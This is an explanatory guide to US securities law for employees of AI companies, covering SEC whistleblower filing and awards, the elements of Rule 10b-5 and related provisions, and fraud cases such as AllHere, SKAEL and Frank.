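# Securities-law violations at AI companies that employees can report

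## Which AI companies securities law covers, and how an employee reports to the regulator

Securities law governs how companies raise money from investors. In the United States it rests mainly on the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. A company may sell shares in a risky or badly run business as long as it does not mislead the people who buy them. An AI developer therefore does not break securities law merely by having an unreliable model, but it may have done so if it told investors the model was reliable while its own test results showed otherwise. Employees are often the first to notice such a discrepancy between what a company told the public or investors and what its own records showed at the time. Under US law since 2010, the SEC pays some of the people who report violations.

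### Private companies as well as listed ones

A security is a financial stake that someone buys in the hope of a return, such as a share or a bond. Options on shares are also securities, and so are looser arrangements in which people put money into a venture and rely on others to make it profitable. The company that sells a security is called its issuer, whether or not the security trades on an exchange.

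Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, applies to any person and to the purchase or sale of any security, including unlisted shares. A start-up that shows false customer numbers to a few venture capital funds can therefore violate it, just as Microsoft could, if the other elements of fraud are present. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology and business.

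Employees can also be victims of securities violations. Private AI companies pay staff partly in shares and sometimes arrange for them to sell those shares before the company is listed. These are sales of securities like any other. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, then a private company, over share buybacks from its employees. It alleged that the company hid from them that outside investors valued it far more highly.

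The antifraud rules apply to a private company's sale of securities whether or not it filed a Form D, the notice of such a sale. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists fraudulent or unregistered offerings, and false statements about a company generally, among the conduct its staff want to hear about. Guides written for AI staff tend to describe the SEC's whistleblower programme too narrowly. *Whistleblower Protections*, from the AI policy group Encode, describes it as a programme for reporting false statements in public company filings. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, includes private companies but says one may fall under the programme if it has filed a Form D. A Form D is useful evidence that a sale took place, and anyone can look one up on the SEC's website.

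A company that goes public must disclose more. Before it first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes the business and its risks and includes audited accounts. Afterwards it must file annual and interim reports and promptly report certain major events, and its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the periodic reports. Employees therefore have much more public information to compare with what the company knows internally. A private company makes many of its claims in pitch decks and investor calls, which most staff never see. The law covers those claims too, but it is harder for an engineer to spot discrepancies in them.

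### Where the AI developers stand in December 2026

Alphabet (the parent of Google and Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for many years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. When an AI developer is part of a larger group, the issuer is normally the parent company. A Google DeepMind researcher would therefore compare internal records with what Alphabet told its investors, and an xAI employee would compare them with SpaceX's filings.

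Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public at $83 each, and was raising another $26 billion at the same price through a private placement whose buyers included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The two sales fall under different registration requirements, but the antifraud rules cover both, so an employee could report a misleading statement made to the private buyers just as they could report one in the S-1 registration statement.

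OpenAI remains private. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing but had not decided on timing. It said some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). SEC staff review a confidential draft S-1 out of public view, and the company must publish the document before it markets the shares. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion.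 In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both figures when investors showed less interest than it expected.

Whatever OpenAI tells investors in its current round already falls under the antifraud rules. Friar told the Associated Press in April that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you", which fairly describes periodic reporting but understates how far securities law applies before listing. The draft S-1 may also give OpenAI's staff something to report early. The SEC accepts information about a violation that is about to occur, so an employee who knows that a figure in the draft is wrong does not have to wait for the public version to report it.

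### Filing a tip

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law defines a whistleblower as any individual, or several acting jointly, who gives the SEC information about a securities violation in the manner the agency prescribes. Companies and organisations cannot qualify. A whistleblower does not have to work for the company they report, or raise the matter internally first.

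To report in the prescribed manner, the employee completes Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral") in the SEC's online portal or sends a paper copy by post or fax. Both versions require a signed declaration under penalty of perjury. The online version includes a question about whether the person is filing under the whistleblower programme. Anyone who wants to be eligible for an award has to answer "yes", and SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024) advises the same answer for people with no interest in money, because it brings additional confidentiality protections. Someone who has already given the SEC information by another route has 30 days to submit the form, either from that first contact or from learning that the form is necessary.

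An employee can file anonymously, but to stay eligible for an award, a lawyer must submit and certify the tip for them. The employee must give the lawyer a signed Form TCR at the time of filing and reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays the award.

The SEC's staff say they are more likely to pursue a tip that identifies the people involved, gives examples of particular transactions or points to non-public documents. An employee of an AI company might give the date of an investor presentation, the benchmark score in it, and the internal test report that shows a different score. A general complaint that management exaggerates gives an investigator little to check. The SEC also cannot act on a safety problem alone, so the tip has to connect the problem to something the company told investors or had a duty to tell them. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto include "underlying safety concerns" in their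 list of what AI staff can report, but the agency has no jurisdiction outside the securities laws and can at most refer a purely technical concern elsewhere.

Enforcement Division staff review every tip. They send promising ones to a regional office or specialist unit, and those about an existing investigation to the team working on it. False disclosures fall within the enforcement priorities that the SEC (2026) set out in its annual enforcement results. The employee may hear nothing for a long time, because the SEC investigates confidentially and generally does not comment on whether a case exists.

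The statute forbids the SEC from disclosing information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity, and the agency will not release it in response to freedom-of-information requests. However, the SEC may have to give identifying documents to a defendant in a public proceeding. It can also share them with prosecutors and certain other regulators, who must keep them confidential too, with some qualifications for foreign authorities. A more common risk is that the reported facts identify the whistleblower. If six people saw an evaluation result, the company may guess which of them reported it, even if the SEC discloses nothing. Congress therefore barred employers from retaliating, and the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

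### Whose information qualifies for an award

To earn an award, a whistleblower must voluntarily provide "original information". *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines these terms. Original information comes from the person's independent knowledge or analysis. The SEC must not already have it from someone else, and it cannot come exclusively from the news media, a government report or a court allegation, unless the whistleblower was a source for those. Knowledge includes what someone observes or hears at work. Analysis can start from public documents but has to reveal something they do not show directly. For example, a former engineer might work out from published hardware figures that a company could not have trained the model it described. A person who adds materially to what the SEC already knows can also qualify for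 that addition.

A submission is voluntary if it arrives before the SEC, Congress or another listed authority asks the employee or the employee's lawyer about the subject. The rule refers to requests directed at the individual, so a letter sent only to the employer should not disqualify its staff. An employee who delays can still lose an award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* summarises the case of a man who told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's decision to award him nothing.

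Some people face tighter limits because of their jobs:

- Lawyers generally cannot use privileged communications, or what they learned while representing a client, unless the rules of their profession permit the disclosure.
- Officers and directors cannot use allegations that someone else brought to them, or what they learned through the company's own process for handling possible violations. What they saw first-hand is a different matter.
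- Employees whose principal duties are compliance or internal audit cannot use what they learned because of that role. The same goes for outside firms that a company hires for such work or to investigate possible violations.
- Outside auditors cannot use what they found about a client in an audit that securities law requires.

When the SEC (2010) proposed these rules, it explained that awards might tempt such professionals to profit from information they obtained through their positions, even though companies rely on them for help in complying with the law. The exclusion generally also applies to a colleague who receives the information from them.

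The exclusion has three exceptions, which cover everyone in the list except the lawyers. The first applies if the person reasonably believes that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The second applies if they reasonably believe the company is acting to impede an investigation. The third applies 120 days after the person reported the information to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer or a supervisor, or 120 days after the person learned it if those people evidently already knew. Outside auditors also face a separate bar in the statute itself, which these exceptions do not remove.

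Some employees at AI companies are hard to place in these categories. A researcher who runs safety evaluations tests models, which is hard to describe as compliance or internal audit. Someone who mainly checks whether the company follows its own safety framework (its published account of how it tests for severe risks and responds to them) looks more like a compliance officer, but the wording of the rule does not settle whether the exclusion applies. Such a person can still tip the SEC, because these limits concern awards, but would be wise to make a dated internal report first in case the exclusion does apply.

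For ordinary staff, the 120-day period is a deadline. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the employee's report as if it had been made on the date of the internal one, which matters if somebody else files in between. A researcher who told the legal department on December 1, 2026 would have until March 31, 2027. If the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, the researcher also gets credit for those.

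### How the SEC calculates an award

The SEC pays whistleblowers only when its action results in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The total award, shared among all the whistleblowers in the case, is between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects. Suppose a court orders an AI start-up to pay $40 million and the SEC recovers $25 million before the money runs out. The case qualifies because the amount ordered exceeds $1 million, but the total award would be between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. A start-up that has already spent the money it raised could pay far less than the court ordered.

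If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, which corresponds to collections of up to about $16.7 million, the SEC presumes the whistleblower should get 30 percent of the money collected, the maximum, unless something counts against them or their help was limited. Above that level, it weighs how significant the information was and how much the person assisted. Using the company's internal reporting system can raise the percentage, while unreasonable delay or involvement in the wrongdoing can lower it. Involvement does not automatically rule out an award. Awards come from a dedicated fund, so they do not reduce what harmed investors recover.

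The SEC posts a notice of each action that crosses the threshold, and the whistleblower must apply for an award within 90 days. Staff who worked with the whistleblower may send a reminder, but the whistleblower is responsible for applying. Once the SEC action qualifies, the whistleblower can also receive a share of sanctions in a related case based on the same information, such as a parallel criminal prosecution. The SEC made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

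### Staff in the UK and the EU

Because Congress opened the programme to "any individual", an employee in London or Dublin can file with the SEC about a company that sells its shares in the United States. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises disclosure by listed companies and takes reports from whistleblowers, but does not pay for them. British law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly mislead someone into investing, and that offence covers private companies. In the EU, the Market Abuse Regulation prohibits spreading false information about traded securities and requires each member state's financial regulator, such as Germany's BaFin or the Central Bank of Ireland, to run a reporting channel. Member states may offer rewards under the regulation. A separate 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including financial rules. The Market Abuse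 Regulation does not cover a European AI company whose shares do not trade on any market, so an employee there would have to rely mainly on national fraud law.

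## When a public statement counts as securities fraud

Most American cases about misleading statements to investors rest on Rule 10b-5, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948). The rule also covers schemes to defraud and deceptive business practices, but employees will usually need the part on statements, which forbids any "untrue statement of a material fact" and any omission of a material fact that makes a statement misleading. The SEC must prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it was material, that the speaker had scienter (a guilty state of mind), and that the statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.

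Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion says, "We release no model until it has passed our safety tests." Its internal procedure lists ten tests, but staff ran only nine before the company released its newest model in March. They skipped the tenth, which measures how much the model helps users break into computer networks, because it would have delayed the launch by two weeks. Whether the statement is securities fraud depends on what the speaker knew, how they worded it and who was listening.

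### The sentence, the speaker and the audience

The sentence looks false because the company released a model that had not passed one of its tests. The company could reply that "our safety tests" meant the tests it chose to run for that model. Courts applying Rule 10b-5 judge omissions "in the light of the circumstances" in which someone spoke, and they read the words themselves in context too. The reply is therefore weak if the company's published safety framework lists all ten tests, and stronger if no one outside the company knew how many there were.

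The date of a statement also matters. If the chief executive made the statement in January, two months before anyone skipped a test, it may well have been true at the time. Repeating it in April would be a new, false statement. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a true statement that later events have made untrue, so an employee's report is stronger if it relies on the April statement.

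Scienter is often the hardest element to prove. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that carelessness alone does not violate Rule 10b-5. The Court left open whether recklessness is enough, and the federal appeals courts have since accepted that it is. They usually define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care by a speaker who knew of the danger of misleading investors, or must have known because it was so obvious.

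If the chief executive personally approved skipping the test, she knew the sentence was false when she said it in April. If instead the head of safety had emailed her that testing was incomplete, and she repeated the sentence without asking what was missing, a court could well call that reckless. If she asked him beforehand and he wrongly told her that all ten tests were done, she probably lacks scienter, even though what she told investors was still false.

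The engineers knew they had skipped the test, but their knowledge may not be enough to prove that the company committed fraud. Courts generally look first at what the people who made or approved the statement knew, and they differ on when to attribute other employees' knowledge to the company. An email showing that someone told the chief executive about the skipped test is therefore more useful to the SEC than a log showing only that the test never ran.

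Junior staff who help prepare a statement are not usually its legal "maker", which the Supreme Court defined in 2011 as whoever has ultimate authority over the statement. A communications employee who drafted it in good faith therefore faces little legal risk. However, the Court held in 2019 that a person who knowingly sends investors someone else's false statement can be liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme.

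The last element is a connection with a purchase or sale of securities, but the company itself does not have to be trading. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a case to continue against a company that had publicly denied merger talks. Justice White objected in dissent that the defendants did not appear to have bought or sold any of the company's shares at the time. The majority quoted an older appeals court ruling that applied the requirement to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to influence the investing public". For a listed developer, such statements can include a blog post or a podcast interview as well as an earnings call.

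At a private developer, the audience matters more. A claim on a slide for venture capital funds has an obvious connection with a sale of securities. The SEC has charged the founder of Joonko, a private AI recruiting start-up, over what she told investors, as Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues describe in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. If a developer makes the same claim only to a hospital that is choosing a chatbot, it may have broken its contract or consumer law, but Rule 10b-5 would probably not apply unless the claim also reached people who were buying or selling the developer's shares.

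### How important the fact has to be

The standard for materiality comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a document that asked shareholders to approve the sale of their company's assets. To be material, a fact must have a "substantial likelihood" of mattering to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding how to vote. The lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider it important. The justices thought this standard was too low because managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivial information. The Supreme Court's standard doesn't require proof that the fact would have changed a shareholder's decision.

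The Court also described a material fact as one that would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The document in TSC did not mention that the president of the buyer, National Industries, also chaired TSC's board. But it disclosed that National owned 34 percent of TSC and had nominated five of TSC's ten directors, so the Court declined to hold that the missing detail was material as a matter of law. Similarly, if the AI developer had already published a table with nine test results and a blank for the tenth, the truth about the skipped test would add less to what investors could already see.

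The U.S. Supreme Court in *Basic* adopted the same standard for Rule 10b-5 and applied it to an event that might never happen. The company, Basic, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. It then accepted an offer from Combustion Engineering at $46 a share. The defendants argued that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that cut-off and said that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company. Because a merger is so important to a small company, talks can be material while the outcome is still very uncertain.

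A skipped safety test raises a similar question, because the harm it might have prevented may never occur. Suppose the developer's staff estimate a 4 percent chance that the model will enable a serious attack on a customer, and that this would cut the company's $50 billion value by 30 percent, or $15 billion. The expected loss is:

0.04 × 0.30 × $50 billion = $600 million

That is 1.2 percent of the company's value, and no rule determines whether that is enough to be material. The Court in *Basic* quoted an advisory committee's warning that nobody can reduce materiality to "a numerical formula". The product helps in judging what investors would care about, but it is not a threshold. A 40 percent chance of losing 3 percent of the company's value also comes to $600 million, yet some shareholders would worry more about a small chance of losing nearly a third of it.

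The calculation must also account for what investors already believed. If they had assumed a 1 percent chance of such an attack, an increase to 4 percent would add $450 million to the expected loss. If they already knew that the developer often skipped tests, the expected loss might barely change.

The company would dispute the 4 percent estimate. A court may give more weight to evidence of how seriously managers took the risk than to the estimate. For merger talks, the Court suggested looking at board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. Rough equivalents here would be a board paper on the skipped test or an email in which executives debated delaying the launch.

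A false statement about an insignificant fact does not violate Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court held this in *Basic*, rejecting the appeals court's view that a company's denial of merger talks made the talks material. If the tenth test merely repeated the ninth with minor changes, the chief executive might therefore knowingly say something untrue without committing securities fraud.

Judges usually leave materiality to the jury. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge should find an omission material without a trial only if reasonable people could not disagree about its importance. Employees therefore cannot expect to be certain in advance that something is material, and they can send the SEC a tip about a possible violation without settling that question.

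### Violations that do not require intent

Rule 10b-5 requires scienter even when the SEC brings the case. Sections 11, 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933 do not require it, but they apply to fewer situations.

| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Deception connected with a purchase or sale of securities | Knowledge or recklessness | The SEC and investors |
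| Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through a misleading statement when offering or selling securities | Negligence | The SEC |
| Section 17(a)(3) | A practice that operates as a fraud on the buyer when someone offers or sells securities | Negligence | The SEC |
| Section 11 | An untrue or misleading registration statement, or one that omits required facts | None for the issuer | Investors who bought the registered shares |

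In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC needs to prove only negligence under Section 17(a)(2) and (3), but must prove scienter under Section 17(a)(1), which covers schemes to defraud. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. In the earlier example, the chief executive believed the head of safety when he told her that all ten tests were complete. Suppose she had also received a weekly release report that showed only nine, but did not look at it before she spoke to investors in a funding round. A court might find that she was negligent for not checking the report, but not reckless. If the company raised money by means of her statement, the SEC could use Section 17(a)(2).

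Section 17(a)(3) fits better when the problem is a practice. For example, a company might send its safety claims to investors in every funding round without asking the testing team whether they are true. Neither paragraph fits well when a listed company makes a careless remark while it is not offering or selling securities.

The SEC often charges Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a) together, which lets it fall back on negligence if it cannot prove scienter. The consequences of negligence are milder. For example, a court can bar someone who violated Rule 10b-5 from running a public company, but not someone who was only negligent under Section 17(a). *The First Real Test* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) describes a case in which the SEC charged the founder of the shopping app Nate under both provisions. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges over wilful violations.

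Section 11 is stricter still. If the company puts the sentence in its registration statement and it is materially untrue when that document takes effect, the company is liable to people who bought the registered shares, even if everyone who worked on the document believed the sentence. Directors and the banks that underwrite the offering can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. It can reduce or avoid damages by proving that the share price fell for some other reason.

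Only investors can sue under Section 11, so the SEC would normally use Section 17(a) for an error in the same document. A private lawsuit does not lead to an SEC whistleblower award, so an employee who finds a false statement in an S-1 would still benefit from evidence that someone should have caught it.

### What investors must prove but the SEC need not

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must prove everything the SEC must, and also that they relied on the misleading statement and lost money because of it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014) confirmed the reliance requirement, but *Basic* had already made it much easier to satisfy for listed shares. The market price tends to reflect what the company has said in public, so courts presume that someone who buys at that price relies on those statements, even though few shareholders listen to earnings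 calls.

Without this presumption, each shareholder would have to prove what they had heard and believed, which would make most class actions impractical. The company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that traders already knew the truth and the statement never affected the price. Justice White thought the presumption too generous. Basic's shares had risen from about $20 to just over $30 during the denials, and he suspected that many who could now sue had never believed the company.

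An investor in a private company usually can't use the presumption of reliance, because it depends on a well-developed public market. A venture capital fund would have to show that it saw the developer's statement and relied on it when deciding to invest.

Investors who sue must also show a loss. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, quotes the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling in *Dura Pharmaceuticals* that paying an inflated price is not itself a loss. Investors usually have to show that the shares fell when the truth came out. If the developer admits in June that it skipped the test and its share price does not change, shareholders will struggle to recover anything. The SEC could still bring a case, although the company would point to the steady price as evidence that the fact was immaterial.

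Since 1995, investors' complaints have also had to identify each misleading statement and set out facts that strongly suggest scienter, usually before investors can demand documents from the company. The SEC can subpoena emails during its investigation, so a tip about which emails to request can lead to a case that investors could not have started on their own.

### Vague praise

Courts do not treat very general praise, which lawyers call puffery, as a statement of fact, because they reason that no sensible investor relies on it. If the developer had said only that "safety is at the heart of everything we do", a court would probably dismiss a claim about the skipped test. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit against the insurer Cigna partly because Cigna had described its commitment to complying with regulations in general terms. The court did not think investors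 would take such language as an assurance that Cigna was complying.

It can be hard to tell puffery from a claim that investors can sue over. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a case against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. A federal court in Ohio decided that calling the model a "fairly magical thing" was puffery. But investors could sue over the claim that it had a "significant advantage" over lending models based on the standard FICO credit score, because that claim was specific enough to check. Another company, Innodata, has argued that calling its AI platform "state-of-the-art" is puffery.

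The developer's original sentence is easier to classify, because a model either passed the tests or did not. Context can also make vague words more definite. If an analyst asks whether the newest model completed its safety tests and the chief executive answers, "We did everything by the book," investors could reasonably take that as a yes.

### Opinions

Adding "we believe" to a claim gives a company more protection, but not complete protection. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued Omnicare over payments from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just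 because it turns out to be wrong.

To illustrate the difference, the Court imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has already launched a higher-resolution model, she has made a false statement of fact, even if she did not know about it. If she instead says "I believe" the televisions have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is true because it describes only her belief.

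Suppose the AI developer's chief executive says, "We believe our newest model is safe to release." This statement is false if she privately thinks the model is unsafe. If she adds "because it passed all ten tests" and it did not, that factual claim is false whatever she believes. An opinion can also mislead by what it implies about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Investors who hear an AI developer call a model safe may likewise assume that the developer finished its usual tests.

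That last argument is difficult to win. The investor has to identify particular facts about what the company did or knew when it formed the opinion, which the Court called "no small task", according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Omnicare Supreme Court Sets Liability Tests for Issuers Statements of Opinion*. *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*, by the law firm Proskauer, stresses that an opinion is not necessarily misleading just because the company didn't disclose a fact "cutting the other way". If one researcher objected to the release and colleagues considered the objection but disagreed, the company could probably still call the model safe. A memo saying that nobody had any data on network attacks would be much better evidence for the investor.

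*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but courts have also used its approach under Rule 10b-5. *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem*, published by Bloomberg Law, examines this development. In 2016 the appeals court in New York applied the approach to the drug maker Sanofi, which had expressed optimism about a drug's approval but had not disclosed that US regulators had concerns about the design of its trials. The court rejected the claim, partly because sophisticated investors would expect regulators to raise such concerns. A plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles under Rule 10b-5 must still prove scienter.

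### Silence and half-truths

If the developer had never said anything about its safety tests, skipping one would not by itself have misled anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) shows how far the law protects this kind of silence. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its shares fell about 41 percent.

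An investor argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by failing to disclose a known trend that was likely to affect its income, as SEC rules require of listed companies. The Court unanimously held that a breach of that duty is not enough for a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements. The omission must make something the company said misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake, who tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert but not if he says nothing about it.

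A developer that skipped some of the safety tests in its own procedure would be telling a half-truth if it said, "Our newest model passed every safety test we ran." Each word is accurate, but investors would probably assume that the company ran all the tests in the procedure. "No comment" generally counts as silence, so a chief executive can decline to discuss testing without misleading anyone.

A company can sometimes be liable for staying silent. The SEC can enforce its disclosure rules for listed companies without proving a half-truth. Section 11 also covers required facts that a company left out of its registration statement. The Court in *Macquarie* did not decide whether pure silence can violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 on schemes and deceptive practices. Because a private developer has few disclosure duties, its employees will usually need to point to something it said about testing,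 perhaps in written answers to an investor's questions.

### Forecasts

Suppose the chief executive says, "We will run all ten tests before we release our next model." This is a plan. If the company later drops a test, that does not prove that she was dishonest when she described the plan.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. An investor's claim fails if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what might cause a different outcome. It also fails if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, so proving recklessness is not enough.

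The safe harbour has large gaps for AI companies:

- It generally covers only companies that already have to file periodic reports, so OpenAI cannot use it for forecasts in its current private round.
- It excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore could not rely on it for forecasts in its S-1, though it can for many forecasts it makes as a listed company.
- It applies only to private lawsuits, so it does not stop the SEC from suing over a dishonest forecast.

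An older doctrine gives some protection to companies outside the safe harbour. It holds that specific warnings next to a forecast can prevent the forecast from being misleading. A standard paragraph saying that results may differ is unlikely to be enough.

Mentioning the future does not protect a claim about the past or present. "We will keep testing every model fully, as we always have" contains both a forecast and a false claim about the model released in March. If executives had already removed the tenth test from the next model's schedule, the chief executive would also be lying about the company's plans. A dated copy of that schedule would be good evidence for the SEC.

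### Warnings about things that have already happened

Companies list the risks to their business in registration statements and annual reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These warnings can be misleading too. Suppose the developer's next annual report says, "If we were to release a model without completing our safety tests, our reputation could suffer." Many readers would assume the developer had not yet done this.

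Investors made a similar argument against Facebook. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. It already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained many users' data. Facebook's shares fell sharply in March 2018, after newspapers reported the scale of the misuse. Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet occurred when it published the report.

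The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the claim go ahead in 2023. It held that presenting the misuse as purely hypothetical could mislead investors even if Facebook did not yet know whether the misuse would harm its business. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without deciding the question.

Other courts have been more favourable to companies. In a 2015 case about the restaurant group Yum! Brands, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio said that risk warnings are about future harm and aren't meant to tell investors about existing problems. A suit over the developer's warning might therefore succeed in San Francisco but fail in Cincinnati. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit.

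The SEC had brought its own case against Facebook in 2019 over the same kind of wording, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle without admitting the allegations. The agency relied on the negligence provisions of Section 17(a) and on Facebook's reporting duties, so it did not have to show intent to deceive investors. To bring a similar case against the AI developer, the SEC would need to know when the test was skipped and whether the people who approved the annual report knew or should have known that it was skipped.

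## Other reportable violations: accounts, internal controls, undisclosed incidents and share dealing

An AI company can violate securities law in ways unrelated to how capable or safe its models are. It might overstate its sales, keep quiet about a security breach or buy shares from its staff at a price it knows is too low. The employees who notice often work in billing, sales, security or finance rather than research.

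### False revenue and customer figures

False financial figures violate the same antifraud rules as false claims about AI. False figures are among the easier discrepancies to prove because an investigator can compare them with invoices and bank statements.

AllHere Education, a start-up founded in 2016, sold automated messaging and later an AI chatbot to American schools. Its best-known customer was the Los Angeles school district, which hired it to build a chatbot called Ed for up to $6 million. In November 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The charges concern the company's finances and contracts, not the quality of its AI. The table compares what she allegedly told investors with the facts alleged in the indictment, as quoted in Law360's *AI School Tech Founder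 Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says* (2024) and Gizmodo's *Another Forbes 30 Under 30 CEO Is Indicted for Fraud*.

| Figure | What investors heard | What the indictment alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue, 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $5,400 |
| Total revenue, 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 |
| Customers, 2020 | 92 | Never more than 31, even by 2024 |
| Cash, end of 2020 | $2.5 million | Less than $500,000 |
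| Revenue, 2021 | $10.5 million | $19,812 |
| Revenue, 2021 and 2022 together | Nearly $22 million | Less than $500,000 |
| Deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | More than $10 million | $1.7 million |

Smith-Griffin also allegedly named eight school systems as customers. Six had no contract with AllHere, and the other two, in Boston and in Prince George's County, Maryland, paid about $27,000 and $30,000 over the life of their contracts. AllHere used such figures to raise about $8 million in 2021. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, she allegedly asked investors for an emergency loan to cover a payroll that she had also inflated. A private equity firm later offered to invest $35 million, at a valuation of about $135 million, but withdrew after examining the accounts.

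The alleged fraud came to light in May 2024, when an investor contacted the company's accountant instead of asking Smith-Griffin and received an accurate financial statement. The investor then held a video call with AllHere's outside financial consultant. During the call, an email arrived that appeared to come from the consultant and described nonexistent contracts. The consultant denied sending it, and prosecutors say Smith-Griffin set up the address herself. The board removed her, and the company furloughed most of its staff and went bankrupt that summer. She has pleaded not guilty, according to Education Week (2026). The two sides were discussing a resolution in 2025, but the case was still open in June 2026, LA School Report found.

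Two of AllHere's investors sat on its board but did not discover the problem for three years. Investors in young start-ups depend almost entirely on management for financial data, according to Axios' *AllHere founder arrest shows it's easy for startups to scam VCs* (2024). An AllHere engineer, by contrast, could probably have counted the active school districts in a database, but might never have seen the slide in which the company claimed 92 customers. Education Week (2024) reported that an insider did raise the alarm in 2024, but about the privacy of pupils' data. An employee who has not seen the slides can still send the SEC a dated customer count, because the agency can obtain the slides from investors.

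Prosecutors brought a similar case against the founder of SKAEL, an AI start-up that raised more than $40 million. They allege that he misstated its revenue and annual recurring revenue (U.S. Department of Justice, *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*).

Staff at Frank, a student-finance start-up rather than an AI company, saw fraud at first hand. Its founder, Charlie Javice, told JPMorgan Chase that Frank had more than four million users, when it had about 300,000. She asked her head of engineering to generate data for the missing customers, and when he refused, she hired an outside data scientist to do it. A jury convicted her in March 2025, and a judge sentenced her to 85 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to create synthetic data, but a request to present it to an investor as real customer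 data is a strong sign of fraud.

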